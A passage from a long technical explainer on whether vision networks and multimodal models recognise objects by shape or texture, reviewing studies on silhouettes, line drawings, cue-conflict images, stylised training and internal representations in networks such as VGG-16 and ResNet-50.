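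The pixel values at an object's edge are also more like a photograph's in a silhouette than in a line drawing. A row of pixels crossing the left edge of a black silhouette might have the values 255, 255, 0, 0, 0. In a photograph of a dark dog on a pale floor, they might be 200, 200, 40, 40, 40. Both rows have a single step from light to dark, and the object stays darker than its surroundings. Across a drawn line, the values are 255, 255, 0, 255, 255, so they drop and then rise again, and the inside is as bright as the outside. A filter that learned to respond to object edges in photographs would therefore match the silhouette more closely. This explanation is plausible and fits the scores, but it has not been tested.

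Silhouettes also have no lines inside the object that a network could mistake for its boundary. A photograph contains edges from the object's boundary, its markings and the background, with no indication of which ones define the shape. The lack of inner lines may help explain why accuracy was higher on silhouettes than on glass figurines or, in the next set of results, edge images. It can't explain why accuracy was higher on silhouettes than on the simple outlines in this experiment, because those had no inner lines either.

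### Sixteen choices instead of a thousand, 2019 to 2021

In the texture paper, Geirhos and colleagues had people and networks choose from the same 16 answers, and found a wider accuracy gap between them on edge images than on silhouettes. In the 2020 data from Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, which covered 16 networks, the gap was about 64 percentage points on edge images and 30 on silhouettes.

People were more accurate on edge images than on silhouettes, presumably because they used the inner contours, but networks were less accurate. Since edge images include these contours and silhouettes don't, a lack of shape information probably isn't the only reason the networks failed.

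The contrast is clearer after correcting for guesses among the 16 choices. The networks' averages fall to about 41% on silhouettes and 18% on edge images, while people's averages barely change, to 74% and 86%.

Unlike the networks of 2016, those in the texture paper did as well in greyscale as in colour. This could be partly because the team kept only photographs that all four networks classified correctly. A network that recognises an object by a wide margin can lose some information and still classify it correctly. The photographs also kept their natural texture in greyscale, whereas the coloured drawings of 2016 may have had less texture for the networks to use.

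These gaps are also historical, since some of the 52 models in the 2021 comparison matched people's overall accuracy. But Biscione and colleagues note that the test suite behind that overall score also includes changes in contrast and spatial frequency (how fine the detail in an image is). A model could therefore make up for poor results on edge images by doing well on low-contrast pictures.

### Fifteen classifiers in 2026

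ImageNet-style classifiers still had trouble with simple drawings in the March 2026 revision of *MindSet: Vision*. Biscione and colleagues tested 15 networks from six families on pictures from 32 ImageNet categories. The pictures were line drawings, dotted line drawings, silhouettes, and shapes visible only through a texture of characters or short lines. A network's answer counted as correct if the right category was among its top five guesses.

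All 15 networks struggled on all of these pictures. They did best on plain line drawings and silhouettes, but the team describes even that accuracy as much worse than people's. The gap grew with dotted and textured shapes. People averaged well over 90% on the plain drawings and silhouettes and stayed above 90% on the dotted and textured shapes.

The team tested newer networks as well as old ones. It used two ResNets as baselines and chose most of the others because they rank highly on Brain-Score, a benchmark of how well a network predicts brain activity and behaviour. Several had trained on very large collections of web images before their final training on ImageNet, including the two ResNeXts, which had first trained on about a billion Instagram pictures. Large training sets were not enough to bring these classifiers up to human accuracy on the toolbox's drawings.

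The size of the gap is uncertain for three reasons. The human figure comes from separate benchmarks rather than from people tested alongside the networks. If the team kept the toolbox's default of white shapes on black, the arrangement on which VGG-19 did so badly in 2018, black shapes on white might have given higher scores. The networks also had to produce an exact ImageNet label, such as "white wolf", where a person might get credit for "wolf". Allowing five guesses reduces this disadvantage, since a network can include several kinds of wolf among them.

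### Multimodal models on complete drawings

Multimodal models did far better on drawings from the same toolbox. Biscione and colleagues tried GPT-4 soon after its release and report that it was good at recognising silhouettes and line drawings but poor with textured shapes. For example, it mistook a banana made of characters for a pair of scissors.

In *Visual Language Models show widespread visual deficits on neuropsychological tests*, Tangtartharakul and Storrs (2025) gave 51 vision tests to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro between August and November 2024. Many of the tests came from batteries that clinicians use with patients. The tests included 36 line drawings and 36 silhouettes, all white on black, made with the *MindSet: Vision* toolbox. The models had to name each object in their own words. For most of the toolbox's pictures, people recruited online typed their own names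 for the objects, with no time limit.

The models matched or outperformed people on the straightforward recognition tests, which include complete outlines and silhouettes. They evidently had no serious trouble with white shapes on a black background. An answer counted as correct if it named at least the general kind of object, such as "wolf" for a white wolf.

This more generous scoring rule could explain some of the difference from the 15 classifiers, but so could the models' much larger size and their training on pictures paired with text. These causes can't be separated using the two studies alone. Running the classifiers again with general categories would show how much the scoring matters.

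A model can also outscore people at naming objects without seeing them better. Tangtartharakul and Storrs note that a person may recognise an object but fail to find the word for it, and that people get tired or distracted during a long session (theirs took about 50 minutes). With 36 pictures, each one is worth 2.8 percentage points, so one or two forgotten names could account for a small lead.

The same models each scored more than two standard deviations below the human average on 16 to 18 tests that people find trivial, a level that clinicians would treat as a significant impairment. They could name separate letters and simple shapes as accurately as people did, but their accuracy dropped considerably when the letters or shapes overlapped. Models can therefore match people on complete drawings and still have serious weaknesses in handling lines.

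### Silhouettes in August 2026

The most recent scores come from Athreya and Malladi, who used 80 silhouettes, half of the texture paper's set. The ten people in the original experiment averaged 71.9% on these. Thirty-four models scored above this average, in two groups that were given different tests.

Nine of them are image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a representation but don't answer questions. The team averaged each encoder's representations of other silhouettes in each category, then assigned each test picture to the category with the nearest average. This is not zero-shot, because the procedure uses example silhouettes. A ResNet-50 scored 73.8% this way, while none of the 16 networks in the 2020 data, which included a ResNet-50, got more than 56% of the full set right without such examples.

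The other 25 of the 30 models the team tested are multimodal models that answered in words. The team gave them no example silhouettes to learn from during the test, but told them in the prompt that the picture was a black silhouette and listed the 16 categories. Of the 23 closed commercial models, 21 beat the human average. The two exceptions were GPT-5 Nano at 69.6% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 68.8%.

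| Model | Accuracy on 80 silhouettes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| People (average of ten) | 71.9% | |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.2% | 66% to 85% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.7% | 70% to 88% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 82.3% | 73% to 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.5% | 74% to 91% |

These are the newest models in the study. For GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, the interval includes the human average, so their lead could be due to the choice of pictures. The other two have a clearer lead over the average person, but not over the best participant, who got 84% right.

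GPT-5.4 Pro had the highest score in the study, 85.1%, partly because the team excluded the 6 of 80 silhouettes for which it gave no usable answer. It was right on 63 of the remaining 74. If the missing answers count as errors, as missing clicks did for people, its accuracy is 78.8%, below the 83.8% of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which answered every question.

Newer models don't do consistently better on this test. GPT-5 scored 78.5% and GPT-5.5 scored 76.2%. Claude Opus fell from 82.5% in version 4.5 to 78.7% in version 4.8, but Claude Sonnet rose from 68.8% in version 4.5 to 82.5% in version 5. Qwen2-VL-7B, an open model from 2024 run on a workstation, scored 82.3%. The test has only 80 pictures, so most of these differences are too small to interpret, but scores seem to have levelled off at around 80%. Some of the remaining errors may be unavoidable because a few silhouettes are ambiguous to anyone.

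The human scores come from brief, masked displays, so the comparison shows only that current multimodal models name these silhouettes more accurately than people who see them briefly.

### The drop and the gap side by side

The older studies allow a rough estimate of how much accuracy a network loses between photographs and drawings, though the photographs showed different objects from the other images. In the 2020 data, people and networks both scored about 96% on ordinary photographs. Networks scored about 73 points lower on edge images and 51 points lower on silhouettes, while people scored about 9 and 21 points lower.

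The recent studies measure only the gap between people and models. Neither Athreya and Malladi nor Tangtartharakul and Storrs tested the models on photographs of the same objects. A model that names 80% of silhouettes may well name nearly all of the matching photographs. If so, it would still lose close to 20 points when colour, texture and inner contours are removed, about as much as people lose.

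| Test | Model | Model's accuracy | Drop from photographs to drawings | Gap between people and model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silhouettes, Kubilius and colleagues, 2016 | CaffeNet, VGG-19, GoogLeNet | About 40% | About 45 points, but from coloured drawings | People ahead |
| Outlines, Baker and colleagues, 2018 | VGG-19 | 5% with five guesses | No matching photographs | About 95 points |
| Silhouettes, Baker and colleagues, 2018 | VGG-19 | 50% with five guesses | No matching photographs | About 47 points |
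| Edge images, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020 | Average of 16 networks | 22.8% | About 73 points | 64 points |
| Silhouettes, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020 | Average of 16 networks | 45.1% | About 51 points | 30 points |
| Line drawings and silhouettes, Tangtartharakul and Storrs, tested in 2024 | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro | Human level or higher | No matching photographs | None, or models ahead |
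| Line drawings and silhouettes, Biscione and colleagues, March 2026 | 15 classifiers | Much lower than people's | No matching photographs | People ahead |
| Silhouettes, Athreya and Malladi, August 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 76.2% | No matching photographs | Model ahead by 4 points |
| Silhouettes, Athreya and Malladi, August 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.5% | No matching photographs | Model ahead by 11 points |

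## Does a drop in accuracy show that a model relies on texture?

In the texture paper, Geirhos and colleagues couldn't tell whether models scored low on silhouettes and edge images because the texture was missing or because the kind of picture was unfamiliar. They therefore designed another test, using pictures that still have colour, shading and texture.

### A cat with the skin of an elephant

A cue-conflict image has the shape of one category and the texture of another, such as a cat covered in elephant skin. Because both cues are present, an observer's answer shows which had more influence, shape if the answer is "cat" or texture if it is "elephant".

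Geirhos and colleagues made these images with style transfer, a method by Gatys and colleagues that uses a trained network to combine two pictures. Software passes a photograph of a cat through the network and records how the units respond at each position, which preserves the layout. It then passes a close-up of elephant skin through the network and records how strongly pairs of units respond together, averaged over the whole picture. Averaging discards position, so this second record captures the surface but not the layout. The software then adjusts the pixels of a new picture in small steps until the network's responses to it match both records as closely as possible.

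The shapes came from the 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, and the textures from 48 other pictures, three per category. The animal textures were mostly patches of skin or fur. Bottles don't have a distinctive surface, so the team used pictures crowded with bottles. They made five images for each of the 256 pairings of a shape category with a texture category, 1,280 in total. In 80 of these, shape and texture came from the same category, which left 1,200 in which shape and texture conflicted.

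Shape bias is the number of shape answers divided by the total number of shape and texture answers, leaving out all other answers. If a network gives the shape category for 150 of the 1,200 images, the texture category for 600 and some other category for 450, its shape bias is 150 ÷ (150 + 600) = 20%.

| Observer | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People (average of ten) | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
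| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

The people had neutral instructions to choose the category they saw, with no right or wrong answer. Another ten people who were told to ignore texture gave almost the same answers. Ten more who were told to ignore shape and choose the texture still had a substantial shape bias. People evidently find it hard to ignore shape even when they try.

A texture answer on a cue-conflict image is better evidence of a preference for texture than a drop in accuracy on edge images. Unfamiliarity could explain the answer "elephant" for a cat-shaped picture only if it happened to favour elephants. However, cue-conflict images aren't ordinary photographs either, and many are hard to recognise. In the later analysis of these data, people gave the shape answer for 77.5% of the images. Their shape bias was 95.9%, so they chose neither the shape nor the texture category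 for about a fifth of the images.

### Making texture useless during training

If networks prefer texture because it was enough to classify their training photographs, training them on images where texture is uninformative should change that preference. Geirhos and colleagues tested this with Stylized-ImageNet, a version of ImageNet in which every photograph has the style of a randomly chosen painting. Two pictures of lemurs might have the brushstrokes of different paintings, so the brushstrokes no longer indicate the category, but the large shapes mostly survive. The team made the cue-conflict images with a different style-transfer method, so a network couldn't do well on the test just by adapting to one program's output.

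A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures had a shape bias of 81%, up from 22%. Convolution itself therefore doesn't make a network rely on texture more than shape.

The team also checked whether local patches were still enough to classify the stylised pictures. They used BagNets, the small-patch networks that Brendel and Bethge (2019) introduced in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*. A BagNet calculates the evidence for each category from every patch separately and then averages it over the image, so the arrangement of the patches makes no difference. The table gives accuracy within five guesses for networks trained and tested on the same kind of picture.

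| Network | Patch size in pixels | ImageNet photographs | Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | No such limit | 92.9% | 79.0% |
| BagNet-33 | 33 by 33 | 86.4% | 48.9% |
| BagNet-17 | 17 by 17 | 80.3% | 29.3% |
| BagNet-9 | 9 by 9 | 70.0% | 10.0% |

Limiting a network to the smallest patches lowered accuracy by 23 percentage points on photographs and by 69 on stylised pictures. Stylising had removed most of the information in small patches, so the ordinary ResNet-50 must have combined information over larger distances to reach 79% on the stylised pictures.

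A patch can contain more than texture, though. Brendel and Bethge looked at which patches gave their networks the most evidence and found that the networks recognised flamingos by their beaks, which are local shapes. The networks often recognised the tench, a large fish, by the fingers of the angler holding it. High BagNet scores therefore show that small patches of a photograph are enough to classify most of ImageNet, but not that texture alone is enough.

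Brendel and Bethge also scrambled photographs with software that keeps an image's local statistics but destroys its layout. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, while people found the pictures much harder to recognize. This is strong evidence that VGG-16 can classify images without global shape. However, the software works by matching responses inside a VGG network, and it doesn't work properly with ResNets.

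### What happened to accuracy and robustness

Geirhos and colleagues also reported practical benefits from stylised training. They tested each network on ordinary ImageNet photographs, on finding objects in the PASCAL VOC collection, and on ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with 15 kinds of corruption such as noise, blur and snow.

| Training of the ResNet-50 | First guess correct on ImageNet | Object detection score | Corruption error (lower is better) |
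|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 76.1% | 70.7 | 76.7 |
| Stylised pictures | 60.2% | 70.6 | 77.3 |
| Both together | 74.6% | 74.0 | 69.3 |
| Both together, then photographs alone | 76.7% | 75.1 | 73.8 |

The network with a shape bias of 81% was trained on stylised pictures alone. It was 16 points less accurate than the ordinary network on ordinary photographs and no better on ImageNet-C overall, where it coped better with noise but much worse with changes in brightness. On a separate set of distortions that the team had tested on people, it beat the ordinary network on nearly everything except blur. Adding stylised pictures to ordinary ones produced the clearest gains in the table, but this makes the training data more varied as well as discouraging the use of texture.

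### What the shape-bias ratio leaves out

Shape bias is calculated only from images for which the observer chose the shape or texture category, so two networks with the same bias can differ greatly in how often they recognise the shape. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019) reports the shares of shape and texture answers separately. It compares networks trained on category labels with networks first trained on a task without such labels, such as working out how far a photograph had been rotated. In the "matching crops" task below, the network learned to give altered versions of one photograph similar representations. The researchers then trained the final layers of every network to name ImageNet categories.

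| Network and first task | Shape answers | Texture answers | Neither | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, category labels | 17.5% | 41.2% | 41.3% | 29.8% |
| AlexNet, matching crops | 12.6% | 29.5% | 57.9% | 29.9% |
| ResNet-50, category labels | 13.5% | 48.2% | 38.3% | 21.9% |
| ResNet-50, rotation | 14.2% | 29.8% | 56.0% | 32.3% |

The two AlexNets have nearly the same shape bias, but one gave the shape answer much more often. The rotation task raised ResNet-50's shape bias by 10 points, almost entirely because the network gave fewer texture answers. Its share of shape answers rose by less than one point. Someone who saw only the ratio might conclude that the network had become better at recognizing shapes.

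The ratio also measures which cue a network prefers, not how well it can use either. A network that could name every object from its shape would have a shape bias of 0% if it always followed texture when the two disagreed, and a network that names very few objects from either cue can have a shape bias of 100%.

Papers even differ in how they average shape bias. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) tests a training scheme modelled on how children's vision develops. It calculates shape bias for each category and reports the median, whereas Hermann and colleagues pool all the images. A few categories with extreme scores can shift the pooled figure without affecting the median, so numbers from the two papers aren't directly comparable.

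*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) proposes a score based on where the correct answer falls in the network's ranking of all categories. A correct answer in first place earns 1, in second place 1/2, in third place 1/3 and so on, and the score is the average. Unlike a count of first choices, this gives partial credit when the correct shape category ranks just below the top.

### How much of the bias comes from cropping

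Hermann and colleagues traced much of the preference for texture to data augmentation, a routine step in which software alters each photograph each time it is used in training. The usual procedure cuts out a random rectangle covering 8% to 100% of the photograph and enlarges it to full size. A small rectangle from an elephant's side contains skin and no outline, but its label is still "elephant". Over many such crops, texture becomes a more dependable cue than shape.

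When the team cropped around the centre instead, shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4% in ResNet-50 and also rose in the three other networks they tried. They then went back to random crops and added changes that disturb surfaces, such as distorted colours, blur and noise. Each row of the table adds to the training in the row above. The last column shows the share of first guesses that were correct on ImageNet-Sketch, the collection of drawings from the web.

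| ResNet-50 training | Shape bias | Shape answers | Texture answers | ImageNet photographs | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.5% | 11.7% | 48.4% | 76.6% | 22.4% |
| Colour distortion | 25.8% | 15.3% | 44.2% | 76.9% | 28.1% |
| Blur and noise | 36.1% | 20.1% | 35.5% | 75.9% | 29.8% |
| Crops of at least 64% | 48.7% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 73.5% | 30.9% |
| Stronger changes, longer training | 62.2% | 38.3% | 23.3% | 71.1% | 30.5% |

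Here the shape bias rose because shape answers more than tripled. The network never saw a painting or a drawing in training. But it lost 5.5 points on ordinary photographs, and Hermann and colleagues found that this trade-off was general when they changed the training to raise shape bias.

Accuracy on sketches (last column) rose by 8.1 points in total, and 5.7 of those points came from colour distortion, the step that changed shape bias least. From the third row to the last, shape bias rose by another 26 points while accuracy on sketches barely changed. The early gain may have come largely from the network learning to handle unusual colours. By the end, something other than a preference for texture must have been limiting its accuracy on sketches.

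Hermann and colleagues also asked whether networks find shape harder to learn. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 directly on pictures in which shape and texture disagreed, using either the shape or the texture as the correct answer. One set showed a large letter built from small copies of another letter, so that both answers came from the same alphabet. Both networks learned the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones. Changing the network's design had little effect on shape bias. Replacing convolution with a form of attention gave 20.2% against 23.2%, and CORnet-S, which is modelled on the primate brain, scored 20.3%. The training data and how software alters them have a much larger effect.

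### Does a preference for shape make a network robust?

Geirhos and colleagues suggested that stylised training makes networks more robust because noise and weather disturb texture more than shape. In *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* (2021), Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues point out that stylising also adds variety to the training data, which could improve robustness whatever cue the network uses.

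To separate the two, they trained ResNet-18 networks on edge images, which keep shape but lack the varied styles of paintings. The images came from 20 ImageNet categories, and a learned detector extracted the edges. Each network trained first on one kind of altered picture, then on a mix of those pictures and ordinary photographs. The team counted the networks' shape and texture answers on 100 cue-conflict images, and measured their accuracy on photographs altered by the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions. The ratio in the fourth column is calculated from the team's counts.

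| Altered pictures in training | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias as a ratio | Accuracy on corrupted photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (photographs only) | 11 | 39 | 22% | 64.7% |
| Stylised photographs | 34 | 2 | 94% | 77.6% |
| Edge images | 46 | 15 | 75% | 62.0% |
| Stylised edge images | 55 | 6 | 90% | 71.8% |
| Stylised edges blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 63% | 79.0% |

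The network trained on edge images gave more shape answers than the one trained on stylised photographs, but was 15.6 points less accurate on corrupted photographs. It was also slightly less accurate on these than the network trained only on photographs. The most robust network was trained on a blend that kept natural texture, and it gave relatively few shape answers. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that stylising improves robustness mainly by adding variety, and that the stronger shape bias is a by-product.

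Part of this argument depends on how shape bias is measured. The team counts shape answers, which puts the network trained on edge images ahead of the one trained on stylised photographs (46 to 34). The usual ratio, which also counts texture answers, reverses the order because the stylised network almost never followed texture. A second test supports the team's ranking. When they cut photographs into a four-by-four grid and shuffled the pieces, the edge-trained network lost more accuracy than the stylised one, as expected if it relies more on layout.

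But the conclusion holds with either measure. Training on edge images raised the ratio from 22% to 75% without improving robustness, and the most robust network had a lower ratio than the least robust one. The experiments cover only common corruptions such as noise and frost, so they don't show whether a preference for shape helps with other changes, including drawings.

### Removing one cue at a time

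In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute the central claim. They object first to the cue-conflict images. A texture made from a crowd of clocks contains many small clock faces, so a network that answers "clock" may be responding to local shape or colour. The texture also fills the whole picture, including the background, while the shape appears only once. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have biased them towards shape.

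The original controls only partly address these objections. In one, Geirhos and colleagues filled silhouettes with texture and left the background white. People still preferred shape, but the networks preferred texture less strongly than before, as expected if the textured background had contributed to that preference. In another, the team told people to choose textures, but these participants used the same icons as everyone else, so this control can't rule out an effect of the icons.

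The deeper objection is that the cue a model prefers when cues conflict doesn't measure reliance, meaning how much the model's accuracy depends on a cue. Burgert and colleagues measured reliance by weakening one cue at a time in 800 photographs, 50 in each of 16 categories. They weakened texture with a bilateral filter, which averages neighbouring pixels of similar brightness and so smooths fur while keeping strong edges. They weakened colour by converting the photographs to greyscale. They weakened global shape by cutting each photograph into a three-by-three grid and shuffling the tiles. For what they call local shape, they did the same with a six-by-six grid, whose tiles are about 37 pixels wide.

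Twenty people took part under nearly the same conditions as in the earlier experiments, but chose from a list of words instead of icons. The table shows how much of its original accuracy each observer kept, as a share.

| Observer | Global shape weakened | Local shape weakened | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
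| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The ResNet-50 with basic training kept about 80% of its accuracy when much of the texture was removed, but only 28% when the small tiles were shuffled. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks depend mostly on local shape, and that better training reduces this dependence. The ResNet-50 with modern training had the same design but was trained for longer, on photographs altered in more varied ways. CLIP, which learned from 400 million pictures paired with text, came closest to people on every measure.

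The team also weakened two cues at once. Networks kept the most accuracy when only shape was left intact, less when only texture was, and almost none when only colour was. This makes it harder to argue that shape seemed important only because other cues were available.

A defender of the texture paper can reply that the two treatments were not equally strong. By the team's own measures, a nearly identical filter left 52% of the texture in the photographs, while the six-by-six shuffle left 18% of the shape. Removing about half of the texture and four-fifths of the shape will tend to make shape look more important. Burgert and colleagues accept that their methods reduce cues without eliminating them. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* also criticises the study for not fully accounting for low-level texture.

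Shuffling also adds straight edges where the tiles meet. To test their effect, the team drew the tile edges from a shuffled picture over the intact photograph. With an eight-by-eight grid, the basic ResNet-50 scored 54% with these lines alone and 7% with the tiles actually shuffled. The lines therefore can't explain the whole loss, but they lowered accuracy a lot without moving any part of the object, a problem that edge images share.

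The comparison with people also supports the claim that networks rely on texture. When texture was smoothed away, people lost 2% of their accuracy and the basic ResNet-50 lost about 20%. The network therefore depended on texture much more than people did, though it depended even more on local shape. Across all 1,000 ImageNet categories, where a network has to tell apart breeds of dog, it kept only 62% of its accuracy on average after smoothing.

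Much of the disagreement disappears once we distinguish preferring texture from relying on it. A network might follow texture whenever it is clear, but still be able to recognise most objects by local shape when it isn't. Smoothing the texture would reduce its accuracy only slightly, because it could use shape instead, yet it would still label a cat with elephant skin as an elephant. It could keep 80% of its accuracy when texture is smoothed and have a shape bias of 20% when shape and texture conflict. Burgert and colleagues have good evidence against the claim that these networks can use little except texture, but weaker evidence against the claim that they usually follow texture when the cues disagree.

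### Recent attempts to raise reliance on shape

If unfamiliar lines are part of the problem, a network could train on drawings before photographs. In *Learning More by Seeing Less*, Li, Liu and Lee (2025) used software to turn the photographs in STL-10, a small collection with ten categories, into line drawings. They trained their network first on the drawings and then on the original colour photographs.

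| Order of training | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on drawings |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 68.8% | 16.7% |
| Drawings only | 10.7% | 62.6% |
| Drawings, then photographs | 73.6% | 29.5% |
| Photographs, then drawings | 13.4% | 66.9% |

Pretraining on drawings improved accuracy on both kinds of picture, and the network needed only 70% of the photographs to match one trained on photographs alone. Pretraining on pictures in the styles of Matisse, Mondrian and Picasso helped less, so variety alone probably doesn't explain the gain. On the full ImageNet set, with a different network, accuracy on photographs rose by less than one point, from 67.9% to 68.8%.

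Li and colleagues also report a stronger shape bias, but their network easily lost much of what it had learned about drawings. It classified 62.6% of drawings correctly after training on drawings alone, and only 29.5% after further training on photographs. The second score is well above the 10% expected from guessing, but it is not a zero-shot score because the network had already trained on drawings.

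The network trained only on drawings could not have learned to rely on natural texture, yet it scored 10.7% on photographs, about the same as guessing. Photographs still contain the objects' contours, so a change in the kind of picture can ruin accuracy even when the new pictures have more cues than the old ones.

Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026), in *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, tried a change that takes much less computation. A max-pooling layer looks at a small window of values and passes on the largest. Dilation spreads the same number of sampling points over a wider area, so later layers receive information from farther apart. They doubled the spacing between these points in a ResNeXt-50 trained on ImageNet, left the convolutional weights unchanged, and trained only the final layer on each new set of pictures. For comparison, they tested an existing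 network with dilated convolutions, which had needed full training on ImageNet.

| Test pictures | Ordinary network | Dilated max-pooling | Dilated convolutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silhouettes | 92.9% | 93.4% | 95.0% |
| Traffic signs | 84.7% | 86.4% | 85.8% |
| Sketches | 54.5% | 53.6% | 57.6% |
| Anime faces | 70.8% | 69.2% | 75.1% |
| Textures | 46.6% | 42.9% | 46.8% |
| Dog breeds | 71.5% | 58.7% | 45.0% |

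Dilated max-pooling raised accuracy on silhouettes by half a point, or 7 of 1,400 pictures, but lowered it slightly on sketches and by 12.8 points on dog breeds. Sawada and colleagues interpret this pattern as a shift from texture to shape and recommend dilated max-pooling only for datasets in which shape dominates. But spreading out the sampling points in an already trained network also gives its later layers input they weren't trained on, which could lower accuracy on dogs even if the network relies on texture as much as before. The fully trained network with dilated convolutions lost even more accuracy on dogs but improved on both silhouettes and sketches, which is stronger evidence of a shift to shape.

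### Reading drawings and cue conflicts together

A drawing test measures how many objects a network can recognize with almost no texture, which shape bias can't measure. It also removes far more texture than a bilateral filter does. A ResNet-50 kept about 80% of its accuracy on smoothed photographs, but a ResNet-50 in the 2020 data classified only 14% of edge images correctly. The filter left about half the texture in place, so losing the rest may explain some of that difference. The unfamiliar lines may explain the remainder, but we can't tell from these two results how much each contributes.

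Shape bias helps to choose between these explanations. Suppose two networks each name 95% of photographs and 30% of drawings, but one has a shape bias of 20% and the other 80%. Reliance on texture is a reasonable explanation for the first network's drop, particularly if it also loses accuracy when software smooths the texture in photographs. It is a poor explanation for the second network's drop, because that network usually follows shape when both cues are present. The second network more likely has trouble with lines themselves, or with drawings that leave out something it needs. The sketch scores of Hermann and colleagues' networks stayed near 30% while shape bias climbed to 62%, which suggests that this second case does occur.

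An evaluator who saw only the drop from 95% to 30% couldn't tell the two networks apart. Even the cue-conflict result doesn't show whether the first network lacks information about shape or has it but doesn't use it, because both tests record only the network's final answer.

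## Is the shape information missing, or present but unused?

A network that labels the outline of a dog "envelope" may still hold information about the dog's shape. Baker and colleagues describe this latency problem. They argue that if a change of texture ruins a network's accuracy, shape probably doesn't dominate its decisions, but the network may encode shape and rely more on cues that were more useful in training.

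An invented example shows how a network can detect a shape and still give the wrong answer. One unit in a late layer responds to dog-like contours and another to thin black marks on white, and the outline of a dog activates both with a strength of 1. The final layer multiplies the contour unit's response by 2 to score "dog" and the other unit's by 5 to score "envelope". The network therefore answers "envelope", although the contour unit alone would be enough to identify the dog.

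Some information about shape can reach a network's output without deciding its answer. When Baker and colleagues filled silhouettes with another object's texture, VGG-19's first guess matched the shape for only 5 of 40 pictures, but it gave the shape's label a higher probability than the texture's for 17 of them. On average, it ranked the shape's label 209th out of 1,000, compared with about 500th for a random order.

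If the early layers discard the shape information, the network needs new features, but if they keep it, retraining the last few layers may be enough. Researchers have to examine the activity inside the network to find out which is the case.

### Comparing the distances between pictures

Representational similarity analysis tests whether a layer arranges drawings the same way as photographs. The researcher records the layer's activity for each picture, then calculates a distance between every two photographs and between every two drawings. The distance is often 1 minus the correlation between the two activity patterns, so it is 0 for identical patterns and 1 for uncorrelated ones. The researcher then checks whether the same pairs of objects are close together in both sets.

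The distances below are invented. For simplicity, the photographs have the same distances in both layers.

| Pair | Photographs | Drawings, middle layer | Drawings, late layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog and cat | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Cat and chair | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Dog and chair | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

In the middle layer, the drawings are closer together than the photographs, but the pairs have the same order by distance. Spearman's rank correlation compares only the order, so it is 1. In the late layer, the drawing of the dog is closer to the chair than to the cat. The correlation is 1 − 6Σd² ÷ [n(n² − 1)], where n is the number of pairs and d is the difference between a pair's rank for photographs and its rank for drawings. The differences are 1, 1 and 2, which gives 1 − 36 ÷ 24 = −0.5. Three pairs are far too few for a real study, but 42 objects give 861 pairs.

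The method compares arrangements rather than the activity itself, so the correlation could be 1 even if a layer responded to photographs with one set of units and to drawings with another. So a high correlation doesn't guarantee that the later layers can process a drawing of a dog the way they process a photograph of one.

### Decoding a frozen network and retraining part of it

A linear decoder is a simple classifier used to test whether one layer of a network contains specific information. The researcher freezes the network, records the layer's activity for many pictures, and trains the decoder to predict a label from a weighted sum of that activity. If the decoder beats chance on new pictures, the layer contains information about the label. The decoder has to be simple because a powerful one could compute the label itself from almost any input. Training it on photographs and testing it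 on drawings shows whether the information has the same form in both.

Fine-tuning means further training a network that has already been trained, here on drawings. If researchers freeze the early layers and retrain only the late ones, any improvement has to come from information the early layers already pass on.

### One network and 42 objects in three styles

Singer and colleagues applied all of these methods to VGG-16. This network has 13 convolutional layers, with five pooling layers that condense the activity and divide these into blocks. Three fully connected layers follow, in which every unit receives input from the whole previous layer. The team tested the network on their artist-made set of matched photographs, drawings and sketches. They counted an answer as correct if it named the object or any kind of it, such as any breed for "dog".

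| Observer | Photographs | Drawings | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 96% | 90% |
| VGG-16 trained on ImageNet | 79% | 14% | 2% |
| VGG-16 trained on Stylized-ImageNet | 79% | 50% | 14% |
| VGG-16 with late layers fine-tuned on drawings | 86% | 79% | 21% |

The ordinary network named 33 of the 42 photographs, but only 6 drawings and 1 sketch. Its internal activity showed more similarity between the image types than these scores suggest. In the raw pixels, the arrangement of the drawings barely correlated with that of the photographs. The correlation rose through the network to the fourth pooling layer, then fell sharply. Photographs and sketches showed a weaker version of the same pattern, and their correlation approached zero just before the output. Drawings and sketches stayed highly similar to the end of the network.

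The team repeated the analysis on an untrained VGG-16 with random weights. The correlation between photographs and drawings rose in this network too, but it didn't fall in the late layers, so training on photographs caused the fall in the trained network. The rise came partly from the network's design, perhaps because even random filters tend to preserve local shape while discarding texture. Training raised the correlation further in some early layers.

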